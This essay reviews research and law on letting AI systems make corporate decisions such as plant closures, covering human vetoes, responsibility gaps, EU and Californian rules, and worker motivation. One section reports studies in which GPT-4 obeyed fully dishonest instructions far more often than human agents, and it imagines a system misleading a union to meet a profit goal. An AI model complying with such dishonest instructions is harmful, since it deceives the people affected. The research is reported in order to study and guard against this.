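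In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) contrast judgement with "reckoning", the rule-driven calculation that computers perform. Reckoning treats data as facts and can include values only if somebody has fixed them beforehand. Judgement includes working out which values matter in the situation, and it takes imagination and empathy. As an example, they write that during the COVID-19 pandemic some countries let infection rates and hospital capacity determine their measures, while others kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic costs.

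Suppose, with invented figures, that closing a plant would add $30 million to a company's value and eliminate 600 jobs. The plant should close if the owners count each lost job as a harm of less than $50,000, and stay open if they count it as more. An AI system can estimate the $30 million from the company's records, but no record contains the right figure for the harm of losing a job.

The owners could choose that figure in advance and leave the rest to the system. Jemielniak doubts that organisations know their aims well enough for this. He draws on Cohen, March and Olsen's classic account of organisations, in which people often discover what they want only while deciding. A director who accepted $40,000 in a planning meeting might revise it after visiting the town. Moser and colleagues add that decisions shape morality as well as follow from it, so directors who stop making such decisions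 may also lose the occasions to work out what they owe to others. They base this on John Dewey's philosophy rather than on evidence about boards.

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) uses Hannah Arendt's political thought to draw a related contrast between algorithmic decisions and practices in which people meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide jointly, sometimes creating something new. A good board meeting has some of these qualities. But the workforce isn't present, so a board that decides well in this sense may still leave out the people with the most to lose.

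A badly chosen measure can also hide the fact that someone chose it. Jemielniak describes a healthcare algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate who needed extra care. Health providers had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Przegalinska replies that this is an argument for choosing better measures and checking them for bias, and she is right that it isn't an argument against algorithms in general. But people had to examine the system from outside to question whether cost was the right measure.

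Faisal Hoque and two co-authors apply a similar idea to middle managers in *The looming AI risk* (2026), an article published by the Swiss business school IMD. A manager who has to give an employee harsh feedback must balance honesty, the employee's state of mind that day and the effect on the team. These have no common scale, so more data wouldn't turn the choice into a calculation. If so, the same is surely true of deciding on a closure. They also argue that people must keep every decision that affects human lives, but this goes too far because it would rule out using a formula to allocate scarce ambulances even if the formula saved more patients.

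### Language models that weigh aims

Much of this criticism, including the claim that AI systems can only serve a single fixed aim, fits older systems that produce a score better than it fits current language models. When the manufacturer asks a language model about the plant, the model can describe the conflict between profit and jobs, propose selling the plant instead, and question the target it was given.

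Przegalinska also objects that critics compare AI with an idealised human organisation. She cites Argyris and Schön's finding that organisations tend to correct errors without changing their existing norms. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster showed how an organisation's culture and routines can stop people from noticing that something is going wrong. For example, a board that has always judged plants by their profit margin may never ask whether it should judge them that way.

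So it is unclear whether directors or a model would consider more of the relevant aims. Even if the model did, its answer would depend on how much weight it gave each aim, which comes partly from the company's instructions and partly from the model's training. If the instructions don't mention the town, choices made by an AI developer on another continent may help determine how much the town counts. Danaher discusses a similar worry about the programmers behind public systems and concludes that handing authority to them would be no more legitimate. The systems may also become too complex for the programmers to understand.

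The ability to weigh aims is also different from the right to decide between them. An experienced consultant might understand a plant closure better than any director, but she would still need the owners' permission to order it. Perhaps an AI system could obtain permission in the same way.

### Authorisation by the owners or the board

One of the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI, is that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers what this meant. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, answered that people don't mind machines making decisions as long as people have decided which decisions those are. A vote by the manufacturer's shareholders to let the system decide on closures with no veto would meet that condition.

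Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a machine's output can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules even if the machine has no human understanding of its role. This is a strong reply to the claim that a machine can never have the right to decide for a company, but it describes how authority arises in practice. Employees may treat a closure notice as binding because the company's rules require it, whether or not the owners had any right to adopt those rules.

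Owners can pass on only the rights they have. If they may close a plant without explaining themselves to the workforce, they can let a system do the same. If they owe employees reasons, the system or somebody acting on its behalf must provide them. A shareholder vote therefore protects the system against complaints from shareholders, but has no effect on what the company owes its employees or the town.

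It also matters who permits an AI system to make the final decision. Shareholders elect directors partly for their judgement, so directors who let the system decide without asking the shareholders give away a responsibility that shareholders entrusted to them personally. Using the system as an adviser needs much less justification, because the directors still make up their own minds.

Greene raised a harder problem, which is how to delegate some decisions to a flexible machine without delegating all of them. A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it, because both of them take this for granted. Shareholders who authorise a system to "decide on plant closures" probably have one or two struggling plants in mind. They may not have considered that it could close all six and turn the company into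 an importer. A human chief executive could propose the same thing, but the shareholders have a better idea of what he would rule out.

Two of the defenders' replies work against each other. A system that only pursues aims the owners set is easier to authorise, because they know roughly what they are agreeing to, but it can't settle which aims count. If the system can revise the aims, it comes closer to exercising judgement, but the owners' vote covers decisions they could not foresee. They could limit the permission to certain kinds of closure and require a new vote every year, but a closure between votes would still be final for the people who worked there.

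### Losing a job to a machine's decision

Suppose an AI system decides to close a plant where a machinist has worked for 22 years. The company pays her properly and the closure makes financial sense, but no person decided that her job should go. According to the dignity objection, the company has wronged her, because respecting a person means taking seriously what a decision will do to her life, and an AI system has never had a job, a home or anything else to lose.

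In *AI decision making with dignity?* (2022), Bankins, Formosa and colleagues studied how workers judge personnel decisions made by AI. They looked at interactional justice, people's belief that a decider has treated them with dignity and respect, for example by showing sensitivity and explaining the decision adequately. Employees who don't believe this may feel like robots or objects. In their written answers, participants raised concerns about justice with both AI and human deciders.

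These findings are about how people feel, but the moral objection is supposed to hold even if the machinist never learns that a machine made the decision, which makes it hard to test. The objection also depends on a claim about what AI systems lack. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish what a machine observably does from people's interpretation that it understands. By that standard, a considerate letter from the system would not show that it understood her loss.

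Human directors, too, might approve 600 redundancies from a spreadsheet without picturing any of the people involved. The company could also ask the plant manager to tell employees in person, listen to them and explain the decision. Sensitivity and explanation, which matter greatly to interactional justice, depend heavily on how people receive the news.

A kind messenger can only help so much. If the machinist asks whether anybody considered keeping her workshop open, the plant manager has to admit that no person did. If she suggests a way to save it, he can't promise that anyone with the power to act will listen. Human directors could reconsider the closure after hearing her, even if they had previously only looked at a spreadsheet.

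The objection is probably strongest when a decision singles somebody out. A closure treats everybody at the plant alike, so it involves little judgement of the machinist in particular. She has more reason to insist that a person consider her circumstances if the system then orders her to move 300 kilometres to another plant although she looks after her father. So does an executive whom the system passes over for the top job after decades of service.

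### What a veto could repair

A veto lets a director overrule the system, but on its own it does nothing for employees who want reasons. The manufacturer's directors could let the closure go ahead without explaining why, and its employees would have no new right to speak.

Danaher feared that no human would be able to review the most complex public algorithms, and that experts would control the review of the rest. The second fear matters less in a company, where a small group of directors already makes the decisions. But the first applies fully, because a director who can't follow the analysis can't explain the decision any better than the system can.

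A veto could still be an important part of a fairer process. If the company invites employees to respond to a proposed closure and nobody has the power to stop it, the consultation is a formality. A director with a veto could hear them, examine their evidence and publish her reasons. Danaher also considered giving people AI assistants to help them understand the algorithms that affect them, but doubted that this would work, partly because large organisations hold the data. A union's model would be of little use in a closure without access to the company's order book.

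A veto does more to answer the judgement objection. A director can stop a closure because it sacrifices something the company ought to protect, even if the system pursued its target correctly. But she gets involved only after the system has chosen the question and most of the options. The veto also helps only if she exercises judgement, and a right to intervene can't guarantee that she will.

The IMD article cites a ProPublica investigation of the American health insurer Cigna as a warning. An algorithm picked out claims to deny, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches, averaging 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied more than 60,000 claims in a month, which would take only about 20 hours at that rate. The doctors had to approve each denial, so on paper they had more control than a veto would give them. Hoque and his co-authors recommend giving managers time to think and real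 authority to override the system. The manufacturer's directors could manage this more easily than Cigna's doctors, since closures are so rare.

It matters to the machinist what a director can honestly tell her. If he studied the closure and chose not to stop it, he can say that he considered her situation and accepts the decision as his own. But the plant would close in the same way if he had never opened the file, and she couldn't tell the difference. The company could require directors to sign a statement that they had studied the closure and agreed with it. However, if the closure couldn't go ahead without their signatures, the company would have replaced the veto with human approval.

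## Who answers for the decision, and what the law reserves for people

If the manufacturer's AI system closes a viable plant because of an error, the workforce will want somebody to answer for it. The system can't resign or pay compensation. Some philosophers fear that nobody else could fairly answer for the closure either, and call this a responsibility gap. A veto could help by giving a particular director the power to prevent the mistake, but if she can't use that power in practice, she may be blamed for a decision she didn't really control.

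### The responsibility gap

Matthias set out the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold somebody responsible only if she had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for how she uses it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for the flaw.
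3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this, because the system had adjusted its own settings since installation. There is also no defect to repair, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to deal with the gap.

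Matthias considered having an expert check every decision made by a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He dismissed the idea because nobody would need the program if an expert were available for every case. That objection has little force in a boardroom, because the manufacturer already has directors and they might consider one closure in a decade. But his other worry, that a machine may have better information than the person supervising it, applies fully to the directors.

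The third step fits today's systems imperfectly, because many language models stop learning before a company starts to use them. Their output is still hard to predict, though, so the argument could survive that change. The fourth step is weaker. The directors may be unable to predict which plant the system will close, but they know that a system with the power to close plants may close the wrong one, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know which it would be. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might answer for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, though not for the particular delay.

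### Too many people to blame, or a company to blame

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible. He argues that people must answer for a harm they caused and had a duty to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug off the death. The parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, engineers, testers, compliance staff and users have all played a part. Kiener concedes that most philosophers don't recognise this kind of responsibility and that his argument for it is not decisive.

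If he is right, the machinist who loses her job can demand answers from the directors who adopted the system, the executives who wrote its objective and perhaps the developer. They could explain why they trusted the system and what they did to test it. She also wants to know why her plant had to close, which is harder for them to answer. Answering, in Kiener's sense, means giving one's own reasons for acting, rather than reporting causes as an eyewitness would. A director who reads out the system's analysis without having assessed it is closer to reporting causes than to giving reasons.

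Another reply is to hold the company itself responsible. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that organisations have long caused harms that no single person chose. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks treating the company as a responsible agent could have avoided this shortfall, for example through penalties on its assets or permission to operate.

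He extends the idea to AI, and would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or someone has arranged to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that the first condition is too demanding for present technology. He adds that a transfer of liability fills the responsibility gap only because there are already good reasons to hold groups responsible, so AI needs no new principle. *Uncovering the gap* similarly reduces the gap to two older problems, harms with many contributors and the responsibility of groups.

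This reply works well for money owed, because the manufacturer owes its employees the same severance pay whether its directors or its software chose which plant to close. It works less well for blame, because a fine on the company falls on shareholders who may have known nothing about the closure, while the directors keep their posts. List therefore allows individuals to be held responsible for their own roles, including authorising what the organisation does and designing how it works. Even without a veto, the manufacturer's directors would be responsible for having given the system its authority. But there might be nobody to answer the narrower complaint that this particular closure was wrong and somebody should have seen it.

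### The moral crumple zone

A veto exposes the person who holds it to that complaint. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that people may blame her for far more than she controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish applies it to the person nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when the system fails and so protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed or managed it.

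Her best example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The tilt then became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the error, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

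The pilots made serious mistakes, but two of them had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots. Elish also explains that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

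A company could easily write the same assumption into a veto. If the system delivers its decision on time, the directors are formally to blame for everything after that, even if they had too little time to use their veto.

Elish also found an exception in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technician had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story broke, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. People on the spot are therefore more likely to be blamed when an accident is public from the first day and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. Someone with a veto over a plant closure is in that position, because the closure is public immediately and the veto is a very visible chance to prevent it.

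Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents, so it can't establish how common such blame is. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four related experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants, with nothing to indicate which member was at fault. They then rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100. The ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, even when participants imagined being the human member. Participants seemed to regard the AI as less free to act on its own, and so held its colleague more responsible.

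The stories were imaginary, the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and a teammate is not the same as a director with a veto. Still, the results give some reason to think that people who can't tell who caused a harm will blame the nearest human. If so, a closure is more likely to produce a scapegoat than to leave nobody blamed.

### When a veto closes the gap

Matthias's first step gives a reasonable standard. A director with a veto who lets a plant close can fairly answer for it, and can't blame the system, if she could find out the relevant facts and had a real choice. In practice, she needs access to the system's analysis and the data behind it, enough time to study them, and the power to stop the closure without having to persuade the whole board or risk her own position.

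If she lacks these things, her veto only makes her someone to blame. Much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever set the deadline, withheld the data or gave her too many decisions to review. These people fall under List's category of organisational design, although their names may not appear on the closure notice.

A director who could have studied the file but didn't bother falls between these cases. She had control and neglected to use it, so she isn't a scapegoat. A company can make such neglect harder to excuse by stating in advance that a director may stop a closure simply because she doesn't understand it. If the rules instead require her to prove that the system is wrong, she will often be unable to act on justified doubts.

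This gives defenders of full delegation some support. Abolishing a veto that nobody can use in practice removes the scapegoat and directs attention to the people who adopted the system. That is more honest than keeping a director's name on decisions she can't influence. But the company could be just as honest by giving her the time and information she needs to influence them. A later section discusses whether directors would then catch the system's errors.

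### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation may also tempt the people giving the instructions to behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues published 13 studies of this in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, they used a standard test in which participants see a die roll and report the result, earning more for reporting higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

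| Who reports the roll | What the participant does | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports the number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | States what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picks data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Sets a scale between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

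Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. A participant who wrote a rule had to spell out the lie, while one who moved a scale towards profit could leave the machine to work out how to get it. Some participants may not have seen this as an instruction to cheat, but that hardly makes the result less worrying. Boards usually give instructions as goals. A system told to "raise the return on our plants" might do so by misleading the union about the order book, and directors might prefer not to ask about its methods.

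The machines were also less likely than people to refuse dishonest instructions. When participants gave fully dishonest instructions for the die task, human agents obeyed 42% of the time and GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an instruction from the user that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. A board could give such an instruction, but it would have to anticipate the particular kind of cheating.

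Rolling dice for small payments is very different from deciding to close a plant. Directors have reputations to lose and their instructions may come out in court, which might restrain them, but they may also have far more to gain.

In *The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations* (2026), He, Ni and colleagues studied leaders who coordinate people and AI systems working together. The researchers' own summary, the Journal of Management Studies' *Beyond Efficiency*, describes four studies in the United States and China, including experiments and a multi-wave field survey. These leaders had to reconcile standards such as fairness and empathy with others such as efficiency and accuracy. They became more inclined to think that moral rules depend on context, which in turn made unethical behaviour more likely. The effect was weaker among leaders who strongly prefer clear answers.

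The summary reports no effect sizes, so the change could be small. Treating leaders who dislike ambiguity as the safer choice is also a little odd, since a closure often requires somebody to keep conflicting values in mind. The researchers' advice is easier to accept. They want companies to name who is responsible for each AI-assisted outcome and to have leaders explain or document such decisions in sensitive cases. Some laws already require parts of this.

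### Who may be a director

Company law reserves some offices for people. Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, puts a board in charge of each corporation and requires every member to be a natural person, meaning a human being. In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Another company can serve as a second director, but an AI system cannot, because it is not a person in law. Kazakhstan's financial regulator raised a similar objection to SKAI, the AI system on the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund.

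These rules settle who holds the office but don't cover how office-holders reach their decisions. The manufacturer's directors could ask the system which plant to close, study its answer and adopt it. Binding themselves in advance to whatever it decides would be much riskier. Section 173 of the British Act requires directors to exercise independent judgement, although it lets them act in ways the company's constitution authorises. Delaware's courts have long refused to let boards give away their core management duties. It is uncertain how a court in either place would treat an AI system with the final say over closures, but directors who kept no means of stopping it would find that hard to defend.

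A veto improves directors' legal position because they remain formally in charge. It doesn't excuse them from doing the work, since they also owe the company a duty of care. The natural-person rules do not themselves require a person to review each decision, anyone to have the power to override it, or the company to record overrides.

### Decisions about individual employees

The rules that expressly limit automated decisions mostly protect individuals. Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for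 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign off on the machine's output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a bank employee's later involvement didn't take the score outside the rule. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply when a manager routinely accepts a system's list of people to dismiss, and would be more likely to apply when the manager merely fails to veto the list.

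The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used to decide on promotion or dismissal. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically while they operate. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. It also mentions the danger of relying too much on that output. Under Article 26, companies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties for employment systems until December 2027.

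A well-designed veto could satisfy Article 14, which requires that a person be able to intervene but doesn't require a human decision in every case. The logged overrides that some people propose would go further than Article 12, which requires logs of what the system did but doesn't require a director to record why she stopped it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter for people who work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. A human veto does not meet this requirement if the machine's decision takes effect unless someone objects. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must also have the authority to override them.

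On 30 September 2026, California adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. It appears to be SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive quotes his complaint that it imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The California State Senate says it passed the new bill by 28 votes to 10.

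As the legislature passed it, the bill bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) adds that when a system is the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate its decision. Workers have the right to know that the employer used AI and to request the data behind the decision. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, notes that these duties add to California's existing regulations. Corroborating a decision requires more than not objecting to it, so here too a veto that nobody uses would probably not meet the requirement.

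| Rule | Human decision | Review on request | Power to override | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware and UK rules on directors | Human office-holders, but no set procedure for each decision | No | Not expressly | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions about a person, with exceptions | Yes, where the employer relies on a contract or consent | Implied by human intervention | Not in this article |
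| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Not generally | Not in these articles | Yes | Automatic logs |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract | Yes | Yes | Written reasons for the worker |
| California's SB 947, as passed | A person must corroborate if AI is the primary evaluator | Access to data | Implied by the review | Notice that the employer used AI |

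The law therefore protects the machinist better from being individually dismissed than from losing her job in a plant closure. If the system selects her for dismissal, European rules may entitle her to a human decision or at least human intervention, and California's rules may entitle her to a human review. If it closes the whole plant after comparing energy prices and order books, most of these rules may not apply, because the decision isn't about her in particular. The main safeguard is then the directors' general duty to the company, which she usually can't enforce herself.

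## What happens to people's motivation

Suppose a court let the manufacturer's directors give the AI system the final say over closures, and the system closed one plant. The company would still need people in the other five to work willingly and tell one another what they know.

Critics make two predictions about motivation when AI makes the final decisions. One is that people will put less effort into their work because they don't want to work for a machine. The other is that managers who lose the power to decide will stop gathering information, even if they have nothing against machines, because they no longer benefit from having it. Either prediction could come true without the other, and the evidence for each is quite different.

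### Leading by example

The idea that people won't work as willingly for a machine draws on an old view of leadership. According to theories of transformational leadership, which the American psychologist Bernard Bass helped to develop in the 1980s, good leaders get people to do more than their contracts require, partly by acting as role models. In 1998 the economist Benjamin Hermalin explained why leading by example might work even on unsentimental employees. A leader often knows more than her staff about whether a project is worth the effort, but they can't just take her word for it, because she wants them to work hard either way. If she works long hours on it herself or gives up something she values, they have a better reason to believe her.

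Suppose the manufacturer asks its five remaining plants to accept a pay freeze while it buys new machinery. A human chief executive can cut her own salary first, and she may lose her job if the plan fails, so employees can see that she shares the sacrifice and the risk. The AI system can't give them this evidence because it has no salary or job.

The company could keep a human chief executive to lead people and let the system make the decisions. Some employees would still work harder for her out of loyalty. On Hermalin's account, though, a leader's sacrifice persuades people because the leader knows something about the plan. If she neither chose the plan nor studied it, cutting her own salary is decent but gives employees little evidence about whether the plan will work.

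In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) tested whether the same managerial choice affects people differently when a person rather than an algorithm makes it. They paired 244 workers with 244 managers online. The workers placed sliders at the exact midpoint of a line, and both partners earned money for each correct one. Before each round, either the manager or an algorithm decided whether the worker would have to reach a minimum number to get paid at all. Workers performed better when a manager imposed the minimum, but not when the algorithm did.

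In a later game, workers whom a manager had controlled were also less likely to trust that manager with any of their money. People therefore do react to the person behind a decision, as the leadership argument requires, but here control reduced trust rather than inspiring the workers. The algorithm also gave workers little to react to, because it chose at random and they knew only that an algorithm would decide.

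### Helping colleagues

The critics have stronger evidence about people's motivation to do what no contract requires. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo and Caprioli, 2024) reports five preregistered studies with a total of 3,153 participants. Prosocial motivation, the wish to help colleagues and others beyond what one's own reward requires, was lower when companies used algorithms instead of people for management tasks.

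*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024), the researchers' own article, describes several of the studies. In one, about 1,000 online gig workers wrote slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated one group, and a person did the same for the other. The two groups' slogans did not differ significantly in quality. The researchers then asked the workers to advise others on writing slogans. Those guided by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse.

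Granulo and Caprioli think this happens because management by algorithm leads people to see others more as objects. A company that measured only the slogans would have noticed nothing wrong. The manufacturer could have the same problem. If an experienced machinist stops showing new colleagues how to set up a lathe, the loss may not appear in the production figures for years.

In another study, participants read about a workplace where a human manager worked either alone or with an algorithm. Even with the manager involved, using the algorithm to evaluate performance reduced prosocial motivation, but using it for scheduling and planning did not.

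The researchers nevertheless advise companies to involve human managers in evaluations and to be clear about who has the final say. They cite IBM, which tells employees that managers can override the algorithm's recommendations on pay. This may be sensible, but their results give little reason to think it would be enough. Regular contact between colleagues looks more promising. In a survey of transport and logistics workers, it seemed to protect against the decline in helping, although a survey can't establish that the contact was the cause.

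### How hard people try

*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) measured effort more directly. The researchers recruited 1,491 Americans who volunteered to write a fundraising message for a food bank. They told some that a group of people would judge the message and others that an AI algorithm would. Some volunteers could also earn up to $1 for a good rating, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best. The researchers timed everyone without telling them.

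Across all volunteers, the difference in time spent was small. Among those who could earn money, people with an AI judge spent 23 seconds less on a task that took about five and a half minutes, which fell just short of statistical significance. Among those who were not paid, the difference was 7 seconds and could easily have been chance.

However, in a comparison planned in advance, an AI judge reduced effort by 11–14%, or 36 to 40 seconds, among the half of volunteers who cared less about food shortages. It had no detectable effect on the half who cared more. Performance pay made people write for longer, but it did not close the gap between the two kinds of judge among those who cared less. Telling some volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would look for sympathetic and emotionally powerful messages also made no difference.

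The reduction seems to be partly because volunteers doubted that the AI could recognise an effective message, and so had little reason to polish one. This doubt accounted for about a quarter of the reduction. The AI judge was GPT-4, which is now an old model, and this part of the reduction might disappear as systems improve and people come to rely on their judgement. But most of the reduction remains unexplained, so some people may simply care less about work that a machine will judge.

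A week later, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and were then invited to write a campaign slogan for no pay. Among unpaid volunteers who had scored below the median, those judged by an AI spent about 20% less time on the slogan than those judged by humans, although this estimate is imprecise.

Who people expect to judge their work can also change what they put their effort into. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to caption photographs of everyday scenes, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Workers who knew that ChatGPT would judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a graduate student (251 characters on average, compared with 229) and took less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). Their captions were worse than captions of the same length from the other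 group. These workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside help, judging by how often they pasted in text.

This suggests that people adapt to what they think a machine will reward. A plant manager who expects the system to read his monthly report might fill it with more figures and think less about what they mean. The result doesn't establish that an AI judge made the captions worse overall, because the longer captions may have made up for some of the loss.

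Companies may accept such losses because machine evaluation is cheap. Almog and colleagues spent a day on programming and paid $11.67 for the AI to grade every caption, whereas three graduate students cost them $6,480.

### A pay cut without complaint

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) is much less favourable to the critics. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues hired 382 people who already played the computer game Minecraft to work in it. Each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After every attempt, a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and paid 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Some workers had a skilled human player as their manager and others had an AI program.

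Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI program that applied rules defined by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, but its workers' reported motivation was not detectably lower, and on average they felt just as fairly treated.

The difference came from how people reacted to a low rating. Workers felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them below their own estimate of their skill, but much less so when the rule-based program did. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see disrespect in a machine's decision.

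Some of the pay gap may reflect the human managers' generosity. They received a fixed 50 cents a round whatever they awarded, so generosity cost them nothing, whereas a real manager has a budget. But if workers had been paid according to their own ratings of their skill, they would have earned about 28 cents a round, well above what the program paid them.

A second AI program, trained on human ratings of recorded games, paid workers only 11 cents. They felt less fairly treated, and their motivation fell. The experiment doesn't show whether the deeper pay cut or the different way of judging caused this.

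These results are hard to reconcile with the follow-up by Abel and colleagues, in which bad ratings from an AI seemed to discourage people more than bad ratings from humans. The tasks may explain the difference. A player's progress towards a pickaxe is easy to see, but the quality of a fundraising message is partly a matter of taste, and people may be more willing to accept an AI's judgement of the player's progress. A decision to close a plant involves both kinds of judgement, so it is unclear which reaction the manufacturer should expect.

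The pay experiment weakens the motivational objection because it contradicts the claim that people inevitably lose motivation under an AI manager. Workers tolerated much worse pay from one, at least for about forty minutes. Dong and colleagues measured motivation by asking workers about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, so they could have missed a small drop. The workers also could not talk to one another, whereas people in a real factory would soon compare their pay.

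But this result would be a strange reason to favour delegation. The risk of resentment, slow work and resignations normally discourages employers from underpaying people. If an AI system can cut pay without provoking these reactions, employees lose some of that protection. Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation". It is wrong whether or not output falls, and the more motivated people remain, the longer it can continue.

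The manufacturer therefore couldn't take a calm workforce as proof that its system had been fair. It would have to compare the system's decisions with an independent standard, such as what similar companies pay.

Dong and colleagues also tested human managers who saw the rule-based program's recommendation before giving their own rating. These managers paid 26 cents on average, and workers again felt unfairly treated when the rating was lower than they expected. Having a person deliver the decision may therefore bring the complaints back. That is a good reason to keep a person in the process, though the owners might disagree.

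### From supervision to the boardroom

In all these experiments, an AI system evaluates or controls somebody's work. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker's *Algorithms as work designers* lists six management functions that algorithms can perform (monitoring, setting goals, managing performance, scheduling, setting pay and ending people's jobs), and choosing a company's strategy is not among them.

A machinist at one of the surviving plants would probably still have a human foreman, and the system that chose which plant to close may never have assessed her work. Since Granulo and Caprioli found no loss of prosocial motivation when managers used an algorithm for planning, she might be just as willing to help her colleagues. But a shift plan can't put her out of work, and nobody in these experiments had a livelihood at stake.

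The evidence applies more directly to senior appointments, because they do involve judging individuals. If the head of production knows that the system will choose the next chief executive, he may concentrate on whatever he thinks it measures and do less to help his rivals. Executives might be as steady as the committed volunteers who wrote for the food bank, but those volunteers cared about a cause, which is different from wanting to run a company.

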